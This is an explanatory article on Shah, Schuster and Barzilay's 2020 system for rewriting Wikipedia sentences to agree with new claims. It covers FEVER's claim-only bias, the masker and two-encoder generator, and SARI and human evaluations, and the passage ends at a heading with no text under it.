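# Automatic Fact-Guided Sentence Modification (Shah, Schuster and Barzilay, AAAI 2020)

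## What was the paper trying to do, and what did it start from?

Fact-guided sentence modification is the task of rewriting a sentence to agree with a newly supplied fact while changing as little else as possible. It belongs to natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In *Automatic Fact-Guided Sentence Modification*, Shah, Schuster and Barzilay (2019) introduced the task and a system that performs it on sentences from Wikipedia. They also used the system to produce training examples for fact-checking programs.

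Darsh Shah and Tal Schuster were graduate students at MIT, advised by Regina Barzilay, a professor there. The two students contributed equally; according to a footnote, a coin toss settled the order of their names. The three posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in September 2019 and presented it in New York in February 2020 at AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence.

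### The task

Volunteers keep Wikipedia's millions of articles current by hand. Bots help, but they mostly fight vandalism or insert narrowly defined information into fixed templates, as Shah explained in MIT News' *Automated system can rewrite outdated sentences in Wikipedia articles*. Shah and Schuster wanted a program that would accept new information as an ordinary sentence.

In the paper's main example, a Wikipedia sentence states that German Startups Group, an investment company, regards 28 of its 42 minority stakeholdings in operationally active companies as particularly significant. The new information is the sentence "It considers 23 of 43 minority stakeholdings to be significant." A human editor would change the two numbers and leave the rest alone.

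Shah and colleagues define the task using a Wikipedia sentence S and a claim C, a short factual sentence. The relation between them, rel(S, C), is agree, disagree or neutral, where neutral means that S contains no specific information about C. If S and C disagree, S is outdated with respect to C. Given such a pair, the system must produce a new sentence S⁺ such that rel(S⁺, C) = agree, while changing S as little as possible and preserving its structure.

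Under this definition, the system takes the claim as true without checking it, and somebody must already have found the sentence that needs correcting. MIT News describes a tool that would search Wikipedia for the right page, but the researchers ran their system on a prepared set of sentences.

Simpler methods fail, as the example shows. Negating the old sentence (the company does *not* regard 28 of its 42 holdings as significant) removes the contradiction but leaves out the new figures, 23 and 43. Appending the claim leaves an article that asserts both sets of figures. Replacing the whole sentence with the claim would remove the contradiction but lose everything else in the sentence, such as the detail that the companies are operationally active.

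### No examples to learn from

The direct way to build such a program is to train a neural network on many examples, each with an outdated sentence, a claim and the corrected sentence. Wikipedia's edit history stores every sentence before and after a change, and other researchers had already used it for work on paraphrasing and sentence compression. But it doesn't record the claim that prompted the edit. Without the claim, a network can't learn which change to make, because a sentence can go out of date in many ways.

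Shah and colleagues turned instead to FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), then the largest dataset for training fact-checking programs on Wikipedia. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages. The annotators first wrote claims that followed from the page, then altered them by paraphrasing or negating them, substituting a different entity or relation, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate stage, annotators labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information to decide. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justified the label.

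These labels correspond to agree, disagree and neutral. In a refuted FEVER pair, the Wikipedia sentence is correct and the claim is usually made up by an annotator. The updating task reverses this, with a correct claim and an outdated Wikipedia sentence. The reversal doesn't affect the system, which uses only the relation between the two texts.

FEVER does not contain the missing triples either. For a refuted claim, it includes the sentence that contradicts the claim, but no version of that sentence that agrees with it. Shah and colleagues therefore use two networks. One deletes the conflicting words, guided by a model trained on FEVER's labels, and the other fills the gaps, after training on pairs that already agree. They call this indirect supervision because the labels show only whether two sentences conflict, not how to repair one of them.

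A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, typically a word or part of a word. A classifier is a model that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, in this case agree, disagree or neutral. An encoder converts text into an internal numerical representation, and a decoder converts such a representation back into text. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines attention as a mechanism that indicates how important a particular word is, so that a network can draw more heavily on some input words than on others.

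### Claim-only bias

FEVER had a flaw, which the same MIT group had documented earlier in 2019. A fact-checking program should compare a claim with evidence, but Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that a model could often predict FEVER's labels from the claim alone. They trained BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapt into classifiers, on FEVER's claims without the evidence. The test data had equal numbers of the three labels, so always giving the same answer would be right 33.3% of the time. The claim-only BERT was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the best system with access to evidence.

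Two of FEVER's creators also found that a model could label many claims correctly from their wording alone. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which scored 61.5% from claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. When they dropped the neutral cases, leaving two labels, the scores were 79.1% and 92.2%. Evidence therefore contributed more in their tests than the eight-point gap in the MIT figures suggests.

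To find the words responsible, Schuster and colleagues ranked two-word phrases by a statistic called local mutual information. For a phrase w and a label l it is

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ].

The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual. The factor in front of it keeps rare phrases, whose statistics are unreliable, from topping the list. The top phrase for the label "refutes" was "did not". In the training data, 83% of its occurrences carried that label, although refuted claims make up only about a fifth of the training set. The share was even higher for "yet to", "refused to" and "failed to". Other phrases, such as "at least one", were associated with supported claims.

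The bias likely came from the way annotators made false claims. The easiest way to falsify a true sentence is to insert "not", and Thorne and colleagues had noticed during trials that most annotators struggled to produce any other kind of negation. They redesigned the interface to highlight alterations containing "not" in order to discourage them. This was evidently not enough, and Thorne and Vlachos later attributed the bias to annotators' "cognitive shortcuts".

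Another possible explanation is that BERT had stored some of the answers, since its original training text included Wikipedia. In slides for their conference talk, Schuster and colleagues gave the example of a claim about the dramatist Trevor Griffiths's date of birth, which BERT can label correctly without evidence. To estimate how much stored knowledge mattered, they trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so they conjectured that stored knowledge was not the main cause.

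That test is indirect because it does not measure BERT's own stored knowledge, and recall of such knowledge is still a problem with newer models. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tested how a modern language model judged 2,795 claims without evidence, with and without the names in them. The model recognised true outcomes from 2020 only when the names were included. Some of that effect may simply be lost information, because a claim without names is harder for anyone to verify.

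### From one pair to four

Schuster and colleagues wanted a test on which the wording of a claim would be useless. Their method starts from a FEVER pair and adds a second pair, written by hand, that has the same label but states a contrary fact. Crossing the two claims with the two evidence sentences gives four pairs in all. One original pair concerns the actor Tim Roth:

| Claim | Evidence sentence | Label | Origin |
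| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Timothy Simon Roth […] is an English actor and director. | supports | FEVER |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Timothy Simon Roth […] is an American actor and director. | supports | written by hand |
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Timothy Simon Roth […] is an American actor and director. | refutes | crossed |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Timothy Simon Roth […] is an English actor and director. | refutes | crossed |

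Every claim and every evidence sentence now appears once with each label. Claims containing any given phrase are therefore labeled "refutes" exactly half the time, so a model given only the claim can do no better than guess.

Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set of 956 pairs from 239 original pairs. Two people checked 285 of these and agreed with the intended label in 94% of cases. The Roth example is debatable. Under FEVER's annotation guidelines, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships. By that standard, the crossed Roth pairs look closer to neutral.

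BERT, this time trained on claims and evidence together, scored 86.2% on FEVER's own supporting and refuting pairs but only 58.3% on the generated ones, where random guessing would score 50%. NSMN, the leading evidence-aware system of the time, fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Part of the drop may come from sentences that contradict what BERT had learned from Wikipedia, such as one saying that Tim Roth is American. The scores don't separate this effect from that of give-away phrases, but in either case the evidence had too little influence on the verdict.

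### The 2019 remedy and its limits

An obvious cure is to train on symmetric data as well as test on it. Schuster and colleagues ruled this out because a large symmetric training set would be "too expensive". They changed the weight of the existing examples instead. Each training example i receives an extra weight α⁽ⁱ⁾ and counts 1 + α⁽ⁱ⁾ times during training. For each phrase j, let b(j, c) be the weighted share of the claims containing it that carry label c. The weights are the solution to

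minimise Σⱼ max over c of b(j, c) + λ‖α‖,

which pushes down the share of each phrase's commonest label, while the last term penalises large weights. After this step the share of "did not" claims with the label "refutes" was 35%, close to an even third.

BERT's accuracy on the generated pairs rose by 3.3 points, to 61.6%, and its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. The test set is small enough that chance could have affected these figures. In five more runs with different random seeds, Schuster and colleagues measured an average gain of 4.2 points and no loss on FEVER.

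That still left the model about 24 points below its FEVER score. Reweighting creates no new sentences, so a few existing examples must carry large weights. If 83 of 100 "did not" claims are refuted and keep their normal weight, the other 17 must each count about nine times to bring the refuted share down to 35%. Better weighting schemes did exist. The two methods in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) use a claim-only model to discount what can be predicted from the claim alone, and they improved on BERT by 9.8 and 7.5 points on the symmetric test set.

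Symmetric training data would probably have been useful, too. Thorne and Vlachos later took a BERT model trained on FEVER and trained it further on about 700 symmetric pairs. Its accuracy on a newer version of the symmetric test set rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, but its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.9% to 78.8%. When they instead mixed the same pairs into FEVER's training set from the start, FEVER accuracy held steady, but symmetric accuracy reached only 79.2%. They attributed the smaller gain to dilution, since 700 pairs is less than 1% of FEVER. A larger gain from mixing would require far more pairs, which people would have to write.

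### One operation for both aims

Producing the altered evidence is the laborious part, because someone has to take a Wikipedia sentence that refutes a claim and edit it as little as possible so that it supports the claim. This is the same as the updating task, so a program that updates Wikipedia sentences can also produce this evidence.

Another pair from the symmetric test set shows how one rewrite can serve both uses. The claim says Telemundo is an English-language television network, while the Wikipedia sentence says it is a Spanish-language one. A system that takes the claim as true should change "Spanish" to "English" and keep the details about the owner. If the network had really switched languages, the new sentence would correct the encyclopedia entry. In a training set for fact-checkers, the same sentence serves as deliberately false evidence. The claim then appears twice, labelled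 "refutes" beside the real sentence and "supports" beside the rewritten one, so the label can no longer be predicted from the claim's wording alone.

Real updates to Wikipedia can also reverse the correct verdict on a claim. Schuster and colleagues cite the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true of the tennis player Simona Halep until July 2019. Once an editor adds her victory to the Wikipedia page, a fact-checker has to change its verdict on the same claim. A model that has learned to associate "failed to" with "refutes" would have been wrong before the win and right afterwards, without using the page either time.

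Rewriting supplies only part of the four-way construction, because it produces new evidence for existing claims but no new claims. Shah and colleagues also applied it only to refuted pairs. This makes "did not" and similar phrases appear under both labels, but it does little about phrases such as "at least one" that signal that a claim is supported.

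## How does the system rewrite a sentence?

The system uses two networks. The masker blanks out the words in the old sentence that conflict with the claim. The two-encoder generator then writes a complete new sentence from the claim and the residual sentence, which is what remains of the old one. The table shows these steps for an extract from the stakeholdings example, with a box for each blank. The rest of the sentence stays the same.

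| Stage | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Outdated sentence | … considers 28 of their 42 minority stakeholdings in operationally active companies … |
| Claim | It considers 23 of 43 minority stakeholdings to be significant. |
| Residual sentence | … considers □ □ □ □ □ □ in operationally active companies … |
| Output | … considers 23 of 43 minority stakeholdings beginning in operationally active companies … |

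The output printed in the paper has both new figures right and keeps the detail about operationally active companies, but it also adds a stray "beginning", a word that appears in neither the claim nor the old sentence. This differs slightly from the MIT News account, which replaces the company with a "Fund A" and describes a system that swaps the two numbers and keeps everything else exactly the same.

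### Finding the words to remove

The masker's training is guided by a classifier, which Shah and colleagues trained first. They used ESIM, a pre-BERT network for comparing two sentences, and taught it to label pairs as agree, disagree or neutral. The agreeing and disagreeing pairs came from FEVER. Because FEVER marks evidence sentences only for supported and refuted claims, they made the neutral pairs by matching each claim with a random sentence from the same paragraph as its real evidence. Such a sentence is usually close to the claim in topic but unlikely to confirm or contradict it, so the classifier can't identify neutral pairs just by a difference in topic.

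This sampling also reduces FEVER's claim-only bias. Every claim now occurs with both a neutral and a non-neutral sentence, so its wording doesn't reveal whether a pair is neutral, though it can still reveal whether a non-neutral pair agrees or disagrees.

Shah and colleagues then froze the classifier's parameters and trained the masker against it. If the classifier could also change during this training, it could learn to label every pair neutral, and the two networks could reach a near-perfect score without masking anything.

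The masker needs to read the claim as well as the sentence, since "28" is a problem only beside a claim that gives a different number. An encoder turns each token i of the sentence into a vector eᵢ and each token j of the claim into a vector cⱼ. Attention then mixes the claim into the sentence:

zᵢ = eᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ cⱼ.

The weights aᵢⱼ add up to one across the claim's tokens. They come from a learned matching score, eᵢWcⱼᵀ + b, so the claim tokens that best match token i contribute most to zᵢ. In the example, the vector for "28" would ideally draw mostly on "23". A second encoder reads the z vectors in sequence and outputs the probability mᵢ of masking each token, so a 1 means the token is masked. MIT News reverses the paper's convention, with a 0 over the words to delete.

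During training, the values of m stay fractional. A token with m = 0.7 keeps 30% of its vector, and the vector for an unknown word is added in its place. The classifier's output therefore changes smoothly with m, so the training procedure can determine whether to raise or lower each value. In use, the masker rounds every value to 0 or 1, so its behavior differs slightly from training. For example, a value of 0.45 weakens a word considerably in training but leaves it intact in use.

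### The price of a deletion

For a sentence of l tokens, the masker minimises

L = −log p(neutral) + (λ/l) · Σᵢ mᵢ.

The logarithmic term shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident that the residual sentence is neutral towards the claim. The other term penalizes masking, with weight λ. Without this penalty, the masker could get a neutral classification by masking the whole sentence.

In a 20-token sentence with λ = 0.4, the value used to produce the masks in the paper's rewriting experiments, each masked token adds a penalty of 0.02. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration, and the logarithms are natural.

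| Mask | p(neutral), invented | −log p(neutral) | Charge for masking | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tokens | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.00 | 3.91 |
| 5 tokens | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| All 20 tokens | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The five-token mask is better because masking the remaining 15 tokens would add another 0.30 to the masking penalty and reduce the logarithmic term by only 0.11. Masking a sixth token would help only if it raised the probability from 0.85 to more than about 0.867.

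On these numbers, masking nothing would be the worse choice even at a far higher λ. Yet when Shah and colleagues trained the masker with λ = 0.5, it deleted nothing. In runs without the syntactic guide described below, the same thing happened at 0.3, although 0.4 worked. A lower penalty per token shouldn't produce fewer deletions, so the problem probably lies in the training process rather than the penalty. Shah and colleagues describe objectives of this kind as unstable to train.

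The syntactic guide is their optional remedy. A parser, a program that breaks a sentence into its grammatical phrases, supplies candidate phrases of 2 to 10 words. Going from the shortest to the longest, the procedure masks one phrase at a time and checks whether the classifier now calls the pair neutral. The shortest phrase that succeeds becomes a target mask m′, with ties going to the one that the classifier finds most neutral. The loss then gains the term

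(1/l) · ‖m − m′‖²,

which pulls the masker's values towards the target.

Checking phrases takes much less computation than checking every possible mask. The stakeholdings sentence has 23 tokens, counting the full stop, so it has more than eight million possible masks. But the procedure doesn't combine phrases, so it finds no target when the conflict is in two separate places. It found a target for 38% of the agreeing and disagreeing pairs in FEVER's training set, and the masker trained on the other pairs without the extra term.

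### Two precedents

The masker builds on work on explaining a network's predictions. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained one network to select the words that justify another network's output. For example, it should select the phrase about a "ruby red-amber color" from a beer review that gives five stars for appearance. They penalized the network for each word it selected, and added a penalty for scattered selections to favour whole phrases.

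Lei and colleagues, though, wanted words that suffice to reproduce the prediction, while the masker is trained to find words whose removal stops the classifier from making it. Lei and colleagues also trained their two networks together and sampled a yes-or-no choice for each word, whereas Shah and colleagues froze the classifier and used fractions. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) later adopted the masker's version of the idea to highlight the words in a piece of evidence that decide a verdict.

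*Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018) similarly deletes and regenerates words, but to change a text's sentiment. To make "The chicken was delicious" negative, it deletes "delicious" and has a network write a negative word, such as "bland". It finds the words to delete by counting which phrases occur far more often in reviews of one sentiment than in those of the other. This works because "delicious" is positive in almost any review, but it wouldn't help with "28", which is wrong only in relation to one claim.

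### Writing the new sentence

The generator extends the pointer-generator, a network that *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) introduced for summarising news articles. An ordinary decoder chooses each word from a fixed vocabulary, so it struggles with rare names and numbers. When See and colleagues gave such a model a story about Muhammadu Buhari's election as president of Nigeria, it wrote unknown-word markers in place of his name. A pointer-generator can also copy words from its input, using its attention weights as the probability of copying each one. Copying suits encyclopedia updates because the new information is often a name, a date or a figure.

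Shah and colleagues had two input texts, the claim and the residual sentence, where See and colleagues had one. They gave each text its own encoder instead of joining the two end to end, because they expected the masker to leave some contradictions behind. They expected this especially where the two texts conflict strongly and the penalty for masking discourages a long deletion. With separate encoders, the decoder can favour the claim where the residual sentence is unreliable. The encoders share parameters, which keeps the model small.

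The decoder writes the whole sentence from the beginning, one word at a time, including the words that the masker never touched. At each step, attention condenses the claim into a vector r₁ and the residual sentence into a vector r₂. The decoder works from a blend of the two:

r = α · r₁ + (1 − α) · r₂.

The network computes the weight α, a number between 0 and 1, afresh at every step. It also computes two probabilities. One, p_gen, is the probability of generating the next word from the vocabulary instead of copying it. The other, p_enc1, is the probability that a copied word comes from the claim and not from the residual sentence. The probability that the next word is w is then

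P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · p_enc1 · Σ a₁ⱼ + (1 − p_gen) · (1 − p_enc1) · Σ a₂ⱼ.

Here P_vocab(w) is the probability of w among the vocabulary words. The sum over a₁ⱼ is the combined attention on all occurrences of w in the claim, and the sum over a₂ⱼ is the same for the residual sentence. The decoder outputs the word with the highest total.

Consider the step just after "considers", again with invented values. Let p_gen be 0.2, P_vocab("23") 0.01 and p_enc1 0.9, and let the attention on "23" in the claim be 0.8. The residual sentence doesn't contain "23", so copying from it contributes nothing:

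P("23") = 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0 = 0.002 + 0.576 = 0.578.

Nearly all of the probability comes from copying the claim.

The formula also shows that the generator took "beginning" from the vocabulary, because neither input contains the word and both copying terms are therefore zero. The reason is less certain, but the generator may have added the word to fill a blank. In training, each blank stood for exactly one missing token, so the generator may have learned to write one token per blank. The old sentence has six words between "considers" and "in", while the claim's "23 of 43 minority stakeholdings" has five, because it lacks "their". A simpler generator that Shah and colleagues ran on the same masked sentence also put six tokens there, counting a stray apostrophe.

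### Learning from sentences that needed no correction

The generator trains on FEVER pairs in which the sentence already agrees with the claim. The masker blanks out words until the sentence is neutral towards the claim, and the generator learns to restore the original sentence from the residual sentence and the claim. Li and colleagues had trained their networks in much the same way, by rebuilding each review from its remaining words and its original sentiment.

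When the system is in use, the original sentence disagrees with the claim, and the method relies on the mask removing every trace of that disagreement. With the six words masked, the stakeholdings sentence looks the same whether it originally said 28 of 42 or 23 of 43. A generator that can restore the up-to-date version from this residual sentence and the claim should therefore produce the same text when the original was out of date.

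Shah and colleagues trained the masker and the generator separately to simplify optimisation. The generator is small by later standards, with one single-layer recurrent network for encoding and another for decoding. They trained it for 50,000 steps on batches of 64 examples.

Because the masks are sometimes imperfect, the system uses a classifier to check whether the new sentence agrees with the claim. If the classifier doesn't detect agreement, the system raises the weights α and p_enc1 above the values the network computed and generates the sentence again. It repeats this until the classifier detects agreement or the weights reach a preset maximum.

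Suppose the masker missed "28", the attention on it in the residual sentence is 0.7, and P_vocab("28") is also 0.01. With p_enc1 at 0.4 and the other invented values unchanged, "28" scores 0.338 and "23" scores 0.258, so the decoder repeats the outdated figure. With p_enc1 at 0.9, "28" scores 0.058 and "23" scores 0.578, so the decoder writes "23". The system doesn't start with high weights because they would discard more of the old sentence than necessary.

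This check tests for agreement, not grammar, so it would not catch "beginning". Because of the preset maximum, the system can also return a sentence that still contradicts the claim. A classifier trained on FEVER may also have learned the claim-only bias. If a claim contains "did not", such a classifier could keep predicting disagreement after the generator has fixed the sentence, and the loop would then raise the weights unnecessarily.

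### Where training and use come apart

The generator learns to rely on every word left in the residual sentence, because in training all of those words belong in the answer. When the system is used, however, one of them may be the error. *Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the false statement "The Second Punic War ended in 301 BC". If the masker blanks out "ended" instead of the year, the network that fills the gap has little chance of producing a true sentence.

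The problem also appears in real outputs. *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) applied mask-and-fill systems, including the one from MIT, to the reverse task, where the evidence is correct and the claim needs fixing. One claim dated the film *Ghost* to 1994. The mask covered most of the sentence but not the year, and the system failed to correct it even though the evidence gave the right year, 1990.

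Masking too much causes a different kind of error. When a mask covers a detail that the claim doesn't mention, the generator can only guess at it, and in training it is rewarded for guessing well. In use, its guess ends up in the rewritten sentence. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, a film producer born in Canada became Chinese-born. Thorne and Vlachos found cases where the topic changed, such as a claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign that became one about her date of birth.

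One response is to add noise to the training examples. Li and colleagues realised that one of their models would learn only to join pieces together, because the pieces in each training example all came from the same sentence. They therefore replaced each sentiment phrase, with a probability of 0.1, with a similar one, if one existed.

Thorne and Vlachos trained their gap-filling network, built on Google's language model T5, with randomly placed masks. They then paired it with a simple masker that blanks out any word of the claim that is missing from the evidence. Human raters judged 40% of its outputs to be successful corrections, compared with 20% when the network had trained on that masker's own masks. The benefit of training with random masks was less clear with Shah and colleagues' masker. Random masks raised the score on SARI, an automatic measure of edits with a maximum of 100, from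 42.6 to 45.2 with automatically retrieved evidence but lowered it from 44.7 to 44.1 with hand-picked evidence.

Thorne and Vlachos suggest that random masks expose the network to a wider range of gaps. They also point out that a model may behave differently on its training data than on new text. That concern applies to the MIT system too, since both of its networks were trained on FEVER.

He and colleagues removed the masker from the correction step. They trained a network to insert errors into true claims, filtered out the poor results, and used the resulting pairs of false and true claims to train a corrector. The corrector's training inputs are therefore complete sentences with errors in them, like the inputs it gets in use. It scored 65.59 on SARI, 10.59 points more than the best system that masks before correcting.

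## How good are the rewritten sentences?

Shah and colleagues tested their system on 201 triples of a claim, an outdated sentence and a correct update. Some came from the symmetric test set, for which people had written false variants of real Wikipedia sentences. The system received the false variant as the outdated sentence, along with a claim that matched the real sentence, and had to recover the real one. The other triples came from real Wikipedia edits that changed a fact, and annotators wrote a claim for each.

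The paper doesn't give the share of genuine updates among the 201 triples. An invented error such as "American" for "English" may be easier to reverse than a real change of circumstances, which can affect several parts of a sentence. But Shah and colleagues noticed that many of the correct updates were small, local edits.

Shah, Schuster and Barzilay compared their system with four simpler ones. Masked concatenation uses the same masker, but feeds the residual sentence and the claim as one sequence to an ordinary pointer-generator with one encoder. Another baseline has two encoders but can't copy words. Claim extension writes the whole sentence from the claim alone, and the paraphrase baseline rewords the claim.

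Crowd workers rated the outputs from 1 to 5 for grammar and for agreement with the claim. They judged 20% of the test items, or about 40 sentences per system. The automatic score was SARI, which compares the words a system keeps, adds and deletes with those of the human edit.

| System | Keep | Add | Delete | SARI, as published | SARI, plain average | Grammar | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
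| Full system | 45.4 | 13.2 | 52.1 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Masked concatenation | 61.7 | 6.7 | 44.9 | 26.5 | 37.8 | 3.28 | 2.75 |
| Paraphrase | 18.7 | 4.2 | 50.7 | 15.9 | 24.5 | 3.75 | 3.65 |
| Two encoders, no copying | 36.9 | 1.9 | 49.5 | 15.1 | 29.4 | not rated | not rated |
| Claim extension | 22.6 | 1.9 | 50.4 | 12.9 | 25.0 | 1.75 | 2.65 |
| Human edit | – | – | – | – | – | 4.80 | 4.70 |

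The plain averages are not in the paper. They are a recalculation from its keep, add and delete scores.

The system has a clear lead in the agreement ratings, though it still scores noticeably lower than human editors. On grammar, it scores only 0.10 higher than the paraphrase baseline, which is too small a difference to mean much. If ratings typically vary by about a point from sentence to sentence, an average over 40 sentences is uncertain by roughly 0.3 in either direction.

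Neither rating measures whether the rest of the old sentence was preserved. A program that just returned the claim would probably do very well on both ratings but would be useless as an editor. SARI is the only evidence of preservation.

### Two ways to average

SARI counts runs of one to four words. For each operation, it calculates precision (the share of the system's changes that the human also made) and recall (the share of the human's changes that the system also made), then combines them into an F1 score.

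In one of the paper's examples, the outdated sentence dates the release of the film *Rio 2* to April 11, 2012, and the claim gives April 11, 2014. The full system changed only the year, while masked concatenation wrote "August 11, 2014". If the human edit also changed only the year, SARI computed on single words, ignoring punctuation, would give masked concatenation 94 for keeping, because it lost only "April". It would score 67 for both adding and deleting, because it made the right change and one wrong one. The average is 76 out of 100, even though the date is false. The error lowers the score more on longer runs of words, but SARI still measures word overlap rather than whether the sentence is true.

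Shah and colleagues took their use of F1 for deletions from *DiscoFuse* (Geva, Szpektor and colleagues, 2019), a dataset for training programs to join sentences. SARI's original definition uses only precision for deletions, and Geva and colleagues objected that this rewards a model for copying everything instead of trying to work out what to delete. Geva and colleagues took the ordinary average of the three F1 scores, but Shah and colleagues used the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, and gave no reason.

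Which system scores higher depends on how the scores are averaged. The full system beats masked concatenation by 31.5 to 26.5 on the geometric mean, but masked concatenation is slightly ahead on the ordinary average, by 37.8 to 36.9.

The geometric mean seems fairer than the ordinary average because it gives a low score to an updating program that changes nothing, which has failed completely. In one of Geva and colleagues' tests, a baseline that only copied its input scored 52.9 for keeping, 0.5 for adding and 0.9 for deleting. The ordinary average of these scores is 18.1, but the geometric mean is 2.9. Other overlap measures also score unchanged text too highly. *FRUIT* (Logan, Passos and colleagues, 2021), which studied the updating of whole Wikipedia introductions, found that an unchanged article scored 78.1 on one standard measure, while a model trained to edit scored 78.6.

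But masked concatenation did not just copy, and the geometric mean is very sensitive to the lowest of the three scores. For both systems, that was the score for added words, which was very low for masked concatenation and fairly low for the full system. The full system's lead depends on this difference. If it had scored 6.7 for added words, as masked concatenation did, its published SARI would have been 25.1, lower than masked concatenation's.

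Added words matter because they carry the new facts. The human raters also rated the full system higher on agreement, by 4.00 to 2.75, which is better evidence for the system than the published SARI score. When Shah and colleagues ran the same comparison on rewritten FEVER evidence, the full system led by 34.4 to 22.1 on the published average and by 35.5 to 33.6 on the plain average.

The baselines also give some idea of which parts of the design help. Without copying, the score for added words falls from 13.2 to 1.9, because the generator replaces the claim's names and figures with other words. The benefit of the second encoder is harder to isolate. The masked concatenation baseline has no separate weight on the claim, so it can't use the full system's retry loop, and that loop may account for some of the full system's lead in agreement.

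### How much the masker removes

Shah and colleagues also tested the masker by itself. With λ = 0.4, the setting used to produce the rewritten sentences, it masked 26.3% of the words in FEVER's development set, and the classifier then classified 80.0% of the pairs as neutral. With λ = 0.5, the masker masked nothing, and 5.1% of the pairs were classified as neutral.

The classifier is a lenient test of the masker, which was trained to pass it. The classifier also makes errors. In one run the masker blanked out every word of every sentence, yet the classifier labeled only 91.6% of the pairs neutral. Since no evidence remained, the other labels were probably based on the wording of the claims.

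For a more independent check, the researchers marked the smallest necessary mask by hand in 151 pairs. Against these masks, the masker had a precision of 27.2%, a recall of 75.1% and an F1 of 39.9. Only about a quarter of the words it masked needed masking, and it missed a quarter of the words that did. In total, it masked nearly three times as many words as necessary. Masking every word gave a precision of 9.3%, so the necessary words made up about 9% of the text.

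The stakeholdings sentence is typical. Six words in it were masked, although only "28" and "42" were out of date. Shah and colleagues list the output as one of three examples they call perfect updates, even though it contains a stray "beginning".

Masking more words than necessary does little harm when the claim repeats them. In the *Rio 2* example, masked concatenation produced the wrong month, which suggests that the mask covered "April" as well as the year. The two-encoder generator could copy the month from the claim, which contained the full date.

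One claim said only that Albert S. Ruddy, a Canadian-born film producer, was born in 1930. The old sentence gave his birth date as March 28, 1940, so only the year needed to change, but the system also changed his birthday to December 18 and his country of birth to China. Shah and colleagues blame the masker for deleting too much. The rewritten sentence is grammatical and agrees with the claim, so a rater could fairly give it high marks on both scales even though the birthday and country of birth are invented.

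Over-masking explains only some of the lost text. Masked concatenation started from the same masked sentences and scored 61.7 for keeping, against the full system's 45.4. The two-encoder generator probably also replaces unmasked words, perhaps because the retry loop makes its output closer to the claim.

Larger models make similar mistakes with figures. Logan and colleagues inspected 100 updates by a model with about three billion parameters and found only supported statements in 50 of them. The most common error, a wrong number or date, appeared in 21. In one example, a model from the same family dated an Indiana politician's appointment to January 2020, although the date in its evidence was March 2021.

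### An outside test

Thorne and Vlachos gave the MIT system a harder test by using it to correct false claims with evidence from Wikipedia. They ran the published code with its original settings and also tried an adjustment that Shah and colleagues suggested, which didn't help. Four colleagues who had not worked on the study judged 200 outputs per system without knowing which system produced each one. They judged whether each sentence was intelligible, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it corrected the error. A sentence that failed one question automatically failed the later ones.

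| System | Evidence | Intelligible | Supported | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT masker and generator | hand-picked | 32.2% | 10.7% | 5.0% |
| MIT masker, T5 generator | retrieved automatically | 90.6% | 41.7% | 23.9% |
| T5 trained on real corrections | hand-picked | 98.9% | 88.9% | 68.9% |

The original system corrected about 10 of 200 claims. With a T5 generator, the same masker led to almost five times as many corrections, even though the evidence was noisier. In that setting, the masker masked nothing in 41% of the claims, and T5 copied those unchanged.

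The change of task partly explains the poor result. FEVER's claims are short, and the masker blanked out about half of their words, so the generator had little text to work from. In the original task, the trusted text is a claim that states only the fact to insert. Here it was Wikipedia evidence, which may contain several facts, so the generator also had to pick the relevant one. The 5.0% should also be compared with the 68.9% that T5 reached after training on real corrections, not with 100%.

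Despite the reversal, people couldn't understand two-thirds of the MIT system's outputs. Thorne and Vlachos found the problem worst for rarer names, which the copying mechanism should have handled well. SARI allows a closer comparison of the generators, because Thorne and Vlachos calculated it for both with the same masker and hand-picked evidence. T5 scored 44.7 and the MIT generator 35.3.

That 35.3 isn't directly comparable with the 31.5 in the original paper, because Thorne and Vlachos used an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean. The geometric mean of their three scores for the MIT system is 21.6. The score for added words was 3.9, compared with 13.2 in the original test.

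The generator was therefore the weaker half of the system, at least on this task. We can conclude less about using two encoders, because T5 differed from the MIT generator in two ways. T5 was pretrained on a huge amount of text before it was trained on FEVER, while the MIT generator was trained on FEVER alone. T5 also took the masked claim and the evidence as one joined input. Pretraining may have mattered more than the arrangement of the encoders, but neither study tested a pretrained model with two separate encoders.

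### Finding the sentence and trusting the claim

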